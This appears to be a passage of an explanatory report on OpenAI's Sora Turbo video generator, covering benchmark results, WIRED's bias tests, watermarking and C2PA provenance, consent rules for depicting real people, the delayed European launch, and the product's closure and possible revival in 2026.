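A single preference score doesn't show what a model is good or bad at. *VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested 18 abilities separately, with about 70 prompts for most of them. AI models answered questions about each video, such as whether food got smaller after a bite, and specialised software checked faces, bodies and camera movements. The researchers found that the automatic scores agreed closely with human judgements.

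They tested "Sora-480p", using five-second clips of 480 by 854 pixels. This was almost certainly Sora Turbo, the only version open to the public, though they don't use the name Turbo. The table shows 11 of the 18 scores, rounded to whole percentages.

| Ability | Sora | Kling 1.6 | HunyuanVideo | CogVideoX-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping clothes the same | 98 | 92 | 83 | 87 |
| Keeping a face the same | 79 | 72 | 76 | 70 |
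| Correct human anatomy | 86 | 87 | 89 | 60 |
| Variety between videos | 67 | 53 | 40 | 43 |
| Unusual combinations | 54 | 44 | 44 | 45 |
| Keeping the number of objects constant | 75 | 76 | 74 | 71 |
| Mechanics, such as gravity | 62 | 66 | 76 | 81 |
| Melting, freezing and evaporation | 43 | 59 | 57 | 67 |
| Requested camera movement | 27 | 62 | 34 | 33 |
| Actions in the right order | 15 | 29 | 27 | 27 |
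| Requested change of colour, size or texture | 8 | 19 | 23 | 24 |

Sora came first in four of the 18 tests and last in seven. It was strong on people and variety, and weak at following instructions about change. It could score well on anatomy despite the errors in the gymnastics clips because the software looked for deformed hands, faces and bodies in individual frames. This test can miss two legs swapping places if each frame still shows a normal body.

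All four models did badly when prompted to show something changing during the clip. Zheng and colleagues suspect the cause is the captions in the training data, which may describe the things in a video but not how their colour or position changes. Sora's machine-written captions could have the same flaw, but nobody outside OpenAI has seen them.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Sora's videos had a lower resolution than the others. The researchers also used a separate program to expand the prompts for the other three models, while Sora relied on its own rewriting. They think the expanded prompts helped those models with physics, so Sora's low physics scores may partly reflect the wording of the prompts.

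### WIRED's test for stereotypes

WIRED's *OpenAI’s Sora Is Plagued by Sexist, Racist, and Ableist Biases* (March 2025) examined what kinds of people Sora showed, which these comparisons did not. WIRED's reporters worked with researchers to write 25 prompts, ran each one ten times and analysed the 250 videos. They kept the prompts minimal, such as "A pilot", to see what Sora would fill in by itself.

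None of the pilots were women, while all ten flight attendants were women. Every college professor, CEO, political leader and religious leader was a man, and every childcare worker, nurse and receptionist was a woman. Ten videos is a small sample for any one job. Even if a quarter of Sora's pilots were women, ten men in a row could still occur fairly easily. The same pattern across so many jobs is much harder to attribute to chance. Skin tone varied more, and half of the male political leaders had darker skin.

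Some stereotypes persisted even when the prompt asked for something else. Seven of the ten videos for "A fat person running" showed people who were clearly not fat. All ten disabled people were in wheelchairs, and none of them were moving. For "An interracial relationship", Sora made seven Black couples and one that appeared white. When WIRED then asked for a couple with one Black and one white partner, half of the videos showed two Black people, one in a white shirt and the other in a black one. Sora had apparently applied the colour words to the clothes, which suggests that some of the errors occurred because it followed prompts poorly.

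The results also qualify Sora's high score for variety in VBench-2.0. The benchmark measured differences in the style and content of the images, and a model can vary the picture widely while still showing every CEO as a man in a suit. Several researchers told WIRED that the videos resembled stock footage and suspected that Sora had trained on a lot of it. OpenAI's partnership with Shutterstock makes this plausible.

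OpenAI spokesperson Leah Anise replied that bias was an industry-wide problem and that the company had teams working to reduce it, including by studying changes to the training data and users' prompts. She gave no further details, except that Sora's videos did not depend on any information it might have about the user's identity. In its system card, OpenAI had acknowledged the bias but warned that overcorrection could be equally harmful. WIRED did not run the prompts on rival generators, so its test cannot show whether Sora was more biased than they were.

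### How far video models have improved

About a year after the gymnastics clips, Tom's Guide tried similar prompts on newer models. Footage from Google's Veo 3 was impressive before and after a flip, but the body fell apart during it. Midjourney's model failed too. The best examples the reviewer found were three clips that another user had made with Kling 2.5 Turbo, though inhuman movements were still visible in slow motion.

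The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026), published in January, describes a more systematic test. Its reporters gave nine dance prompts to each of four models (Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.5 and Hailuo 2.3) and made one video per prompt, 36 in all. Someone danced in 35 of the videos, often convincingly. Eleven had faults such as limbs that dissolved and re-formed, or heads that turned independently of the body. The Markup called this a significant improvement on its first tests in late 2024, but gave no count from those tests.

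None of the 36 videos showed the dance the reporters requested, even when it was a well-known one such as the Macarena. Describing the movements step by step did not help. Newer models do better with some other precise requests. In *AI video supertest*, Taylor-Watt asked for a delivery scooter stopping at a red light in Bath, with a slogan on its box that had to stay readable as the camera circled. Veo 3.1 followed the whole prompt with no obvious signs of AI, while Sora 2 spelled the slogan correctly but failed other parts of the prompt.

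## Watermarks, real people and European access, 2024 to 2026

As generated video improves, it becomes harder for viewers to tell by eye where a clip came from. For Sora Turbo, OpenAI used a visible watermark, C2PA metadata (a signed record of a file's origin) and a search tool for its own investigators. It also restricted uploads of people and kept Sora out of most of Europe. All of these measures changed before the product closed in 2026.

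### How OpenAI marked Sora's videos

In its launch post, OpenAI promised "visible watermarks by default", but it made an exception for paying users. Only subscribers could make videos, so the exception could have covered everyone. The system card doesn't specify which plan qualified, but OpenAI sold watermark-free downloads as part of Pro, so downloads on the Plus plan kept the watermark. The sharpest and longest videos, which only Pro offered, could therefore be downloaded without a watermark.

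The metadata was the only sign of origin that came with an unmarked video file. C2PA is an industry standard for such metadata. The exporting software writes a short statement, for example that an AI tool made the video, and calculates a hash, a string of characters that changes if the file's contents change. The company signs both with a secret cryptographic key. A checker uses the matching public certificate to confirm who signed the record, and recalculates the hash to confirm that nobody has altered the video since. When The Decoder checked a Sora clip from January 2026, the result showed OpenAI as the issuer and an AI tool as the video's source.

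A valid record shows where a file came from, but not whether the caption beside it is true. Plenty of genuine footage has no record and a Sora video can easily lose its own, so a missing record shows very little. OpenAI has acknowledged that uploading, resizing, converting or taking a screenshot of a file can remove or break the metadata. Social networks usually compress videos again after upload, which produces a new file that no longer matches the signed hash, and the record disappears unless the network deliberately preserves it.

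Some copies lacked C2PA metadata from the start. The Decoder's clip had it when downloaded the official way, but not when saved by right-clicking. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports finding the metadata only in videos downloaded without the visible mark, although OpenAI had written that "All Sora videos also embed C2PA metadata". That sentence comes from OpenAI's documents for Sora 2, so the test is weak evidence about Turbo in 2024. If the post is right, cropping out the visible mark would leave a video with neither signal, though it would also remove much of the picture.

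OpenAI's internal search could still work on such a copy because it looked for a match in the video itself, using what OpenAI called "technical attributes" of Sora's output. OpenAI said its investigators could use the tool to judge "with high confidence" whether Sora had made a clip, but published no error rate. Journalists and human rights groups couldn't run the search. In 2024 OpenAI said it hoped to test the tool with outside organisations, but in March 2026 it still described its search tools, which by then also covered sound, as internal.

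### What platforms did with the metadata

Few viewers will run a video through a C2PA checker, so the metadata helps most people only if a social network reads it and displays a label. The Washington Post tested this by uploading an AI-generated video to eight large platforms. According to the article's text in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, and it put the notice in the video's description. All eight removed the metadata from the file, so nobody who downloaded the clip there could check its origin.

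Larger audits found more labels, but platforms still missed many posts. Indicator, a publication about online deception, made 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Its *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports the highest rate, 67%, for LinkedIn and Pinterest. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram only 15 of 105 images.

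Those totals combine several generators, so they don't measure Sora Turbo alone. Results depend on the generator because companies write the same information in different ways. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for news media, noted that Pinterest recognised OpenAI's C2PA records but missed Google's. OpenAI had done its part by attaching a readable record, but the metadata could not provide the transparency promised at launch while platforms discarded or ignored it.

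OpenAI's later choices suggest that it saw the weakness. When it released Sora 2 in September 2025, every video had a visible watermark, according to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025). By March 2026 the company said only that "many" videos had one, which moved around the picture and included the creator's name. OpenAI has since added Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, SynthID, starting with images rather than video, to help preserve information about a file's origin when metadata is lost.

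### Who could upload pictures of people

At launch, OpenAI let only a few testers upload pictures of people. It moderated their uploads especially strictly, showed them reminders of the rules, monitored what they made and barred pictures of minors. Any subscriber could still describe an invented person in a prompt, so the Associated Press was too broad in reporting that only these testers could "make videos of humans".

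OpenAI checked typed names separately. It rewrote prompts to remove public figures' names, and expected this also to reduce the risk of reproducing a private person named in a prompt. Another filter flagged requests to show people in harmful or misleading ways.

These checks worked better for celebrities than for the private individuals and minor officials Gregory was worried about, because OpenAI cannot put everyone's name on a list. His concern came from WITNESS's eighteen months of running a rapid-response service for suspected deepfakes, during which it had found that such people were targets too.

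For most people, the limit on uploads was a more important protection than the name filters. Sora was unlikely to have learned a private person's face, so the name alone was probably not much use to an abuser. A photograph supplies the face, and a filter can't detect from the picture whether the person has agreed. OpenAI had said from the start that it intended to relax the upload limit.

The limit was still in place when Sora reached Europe at the end of February 2025. By July, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* barred ChatGPT and Sora users from editing pictures or videos of real people without their explicit consent. More users could probably upload such material by then, since the rule would make little sense if hardly anyone could. But the rule also covered image editing in ChatGPT, and it doesn't establish when, or whether, every Sora subscriber got the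 feature.

### Consent in Sora 2

With Sora 2, OpenAI restricted all video uploads and uploads of realistic images of people. To appear in videos, users could instead record themselves once, with video and sound, so that the app could verify their identity and capture their face and voice. They chose who could use the resulting "cameo", which OpenAI later renamed a "character". They could withdraw that permission and see every video made with their cameo, including other people's drafts. OpenAI blocked videos of other real people.

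This was a much better test of consent than the 2024 pilot, because permission came from the person shown and not from the uploader. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) also included some of the figures missing from the first card. For sexual content that used a person's likeness, OpenAI's checks stopped 98.4% of unsafe videos and wrongly blocked 2.4% of harmless ones. The card gave no results for impersonation or fraud, where an ordinary, non-sexual video can cause harm.

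OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), dated 23 March, allowed users to make videos from photos of family and friends if they declared that everyone pictured had consented. OpenAI still blocked public figures unless they had set up a character. It applied stricter limits to videos made from photos than to characters, and always watermarked these videos when users shared them. OpenAI had banned photos of children in the 2024 pilot, but now allowed them under tighter moderation.

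Users could easily make a false declaration, and the person in the photo might never learn of it. The watermark would warn viewers that the video was artificial, but it wouldn't help someone who had never agreed to appear. The limits on content were therefore the more useful safeguard. OpenAI announced Sora's closure the next day, so there was little time to see how well those limits worked.

### The 81-day delay in Europe

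OpenAI launched Sora wherever ChatGPT was available, except in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). In the launch livestream, Sam Altman said OpenAI would "try our hardest" to release it there but had no timeline, Futurism reported. Sora became available in these countries on 28 February 2025, 81 days after the first release.

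Altman wrote on launch day that the delay was to "comply with regulation" and warned that Europe might get other products late or not at all, according to AFP's *OpenAI launches Sora video generator in EU, Britain* (2025). The words AFP quoted do not name a law, but The Decoder's *OpenAI brings Sora video generator to UK and EU* reports that he attributed the delay partly to the EU's rules on AI.

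The press speculated about why Sora was delayed in Europe. Futurism suspected data protection law, because similar concerns had probably delayed ChatGPT's voice mode there. Techzine's *Sora is now available in the EU, was patience a virtue?* doubted that the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, was the cause. It also noted that Apple had blamed a different law, the Digital Markets Act, for holding back its own AI features.

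The AI Act and the Digital Markets Act are EU laws, so they cannot directly explain why OpenAI also left out Britain and Switzerland. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models also did not take effect until August 2025, five months after Sora opened in Europe. Data protection law fits the list of excluded countries better, since Britain and Switzerland have laws broadly similar to the EU's. Or OpenAI may simply have treated the whole region as one launch. Leaving the region out also limited demand, which the company could not meet even in the countries where it released Sora.

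*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), a study by GovAI, a research centre for AI policy, examined 375 releases of language models by OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The companies had delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. The study tentatively attributed 56 of 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, most often data protection, and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. It did not cover Sora, which is not a language model, but it suggests that images, audio and live video face greater barriers than text. The findings make Altman's explanation believable but don't show which law held Sora back.

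Europeans seem to have received the same product as users elsewhere. Techzine found it entirely in line with the existing version, and The Decoder described the familiar editing tools and a Pro plan with the same main limits. Any changes OpenAI made to satisfy regulators may have been to its paperwork or its handling of personal data, which subscribers would not see. Techzine thought Europeans had lost little by waiting two months. It was more concerned about European companies, which have to comply with the same laws before they can launch at all.

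### Replacement and closure

When OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, first in the United States and Canada, it wrote that "Sora 1 Turbo will remain available" and that users' existing work would stay in their libraries. Less than six months later, on 13 March 2026, it retired the older model in the United States. In a forum notice, *Sora 1 Sunset for US users on March 13, 2026*, OpenAI warned that it would remove all of these users' images and videos. Nothing moved across automatically, so users had to export whatever they wanted to keep, and they also lost Sora's image generator (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

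People in countries without Sora 2 kept the old version. According to Gizmodo, the new app spread to parts of Asia but never reached Europe. Europeans, who had received Sora Turbo later than most users, were therefore among the last who could still use it.

On 24 March, eleven days after the American retirement, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora altogether. The website and app shut down on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the API, which developers used to include Sora in their own products.

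The reported reasons for discontinuing Sora were mainly money and computing power. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it wanted to narrow its focus, and notes that Sora used a lot of computing capacity while OpenAI faced growing competition from Anthropic and Google. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company wanted to move resources to more profitable work. These reasons fit Sora's history, because OpenAI had worried about the cost of running it since early 2024 and had twice run short of capacity.

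Digital Watch's *OpenAI sunsets Sora app after 6 months of scrutiny* reports that the decision to close Sora followed months of concern about deepfakes and copyright. Those concerns may have made Sora less attractive to keep, but the timing alone doesn't show that they caused the closure. Despite the copyright concerns, Disney, a large rights holder, had agreed to license characters such as Mickey Mouse for use in Sora and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the two companies wound down that partnership too.

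### The revival talks

Sora may return under another company. The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that Katzenberg, a Hollywood executive, and Bill Peebles, Sora's former head, were starting a company to train video models for filmmakers. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* then reported a possible shortcut in October 2026.

According to a summary by the Chinese technology site 智东西, *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), OpenAI was negotiating to let the startup adapt Sora and sell software or services based on it, in return for shares in the new company. The two sides had not settled whether the startup would receive the model's weights, and neither had commented publicly by 13 October. Later that month, The Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off* still described the founders as teaming up to launch their company.

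The talks probably concern Sora 2, since The Information describes the model as the one behind the social app. OpenAI's prompt filters, output checks and C2PA signatures were separate from the video model. If a startup received the weights and ran its own copy, it would have to license or rebuild the filters and sign its videos in its own name. OpenAI's investigators could trace those videos only if the startup shared the necessary data.
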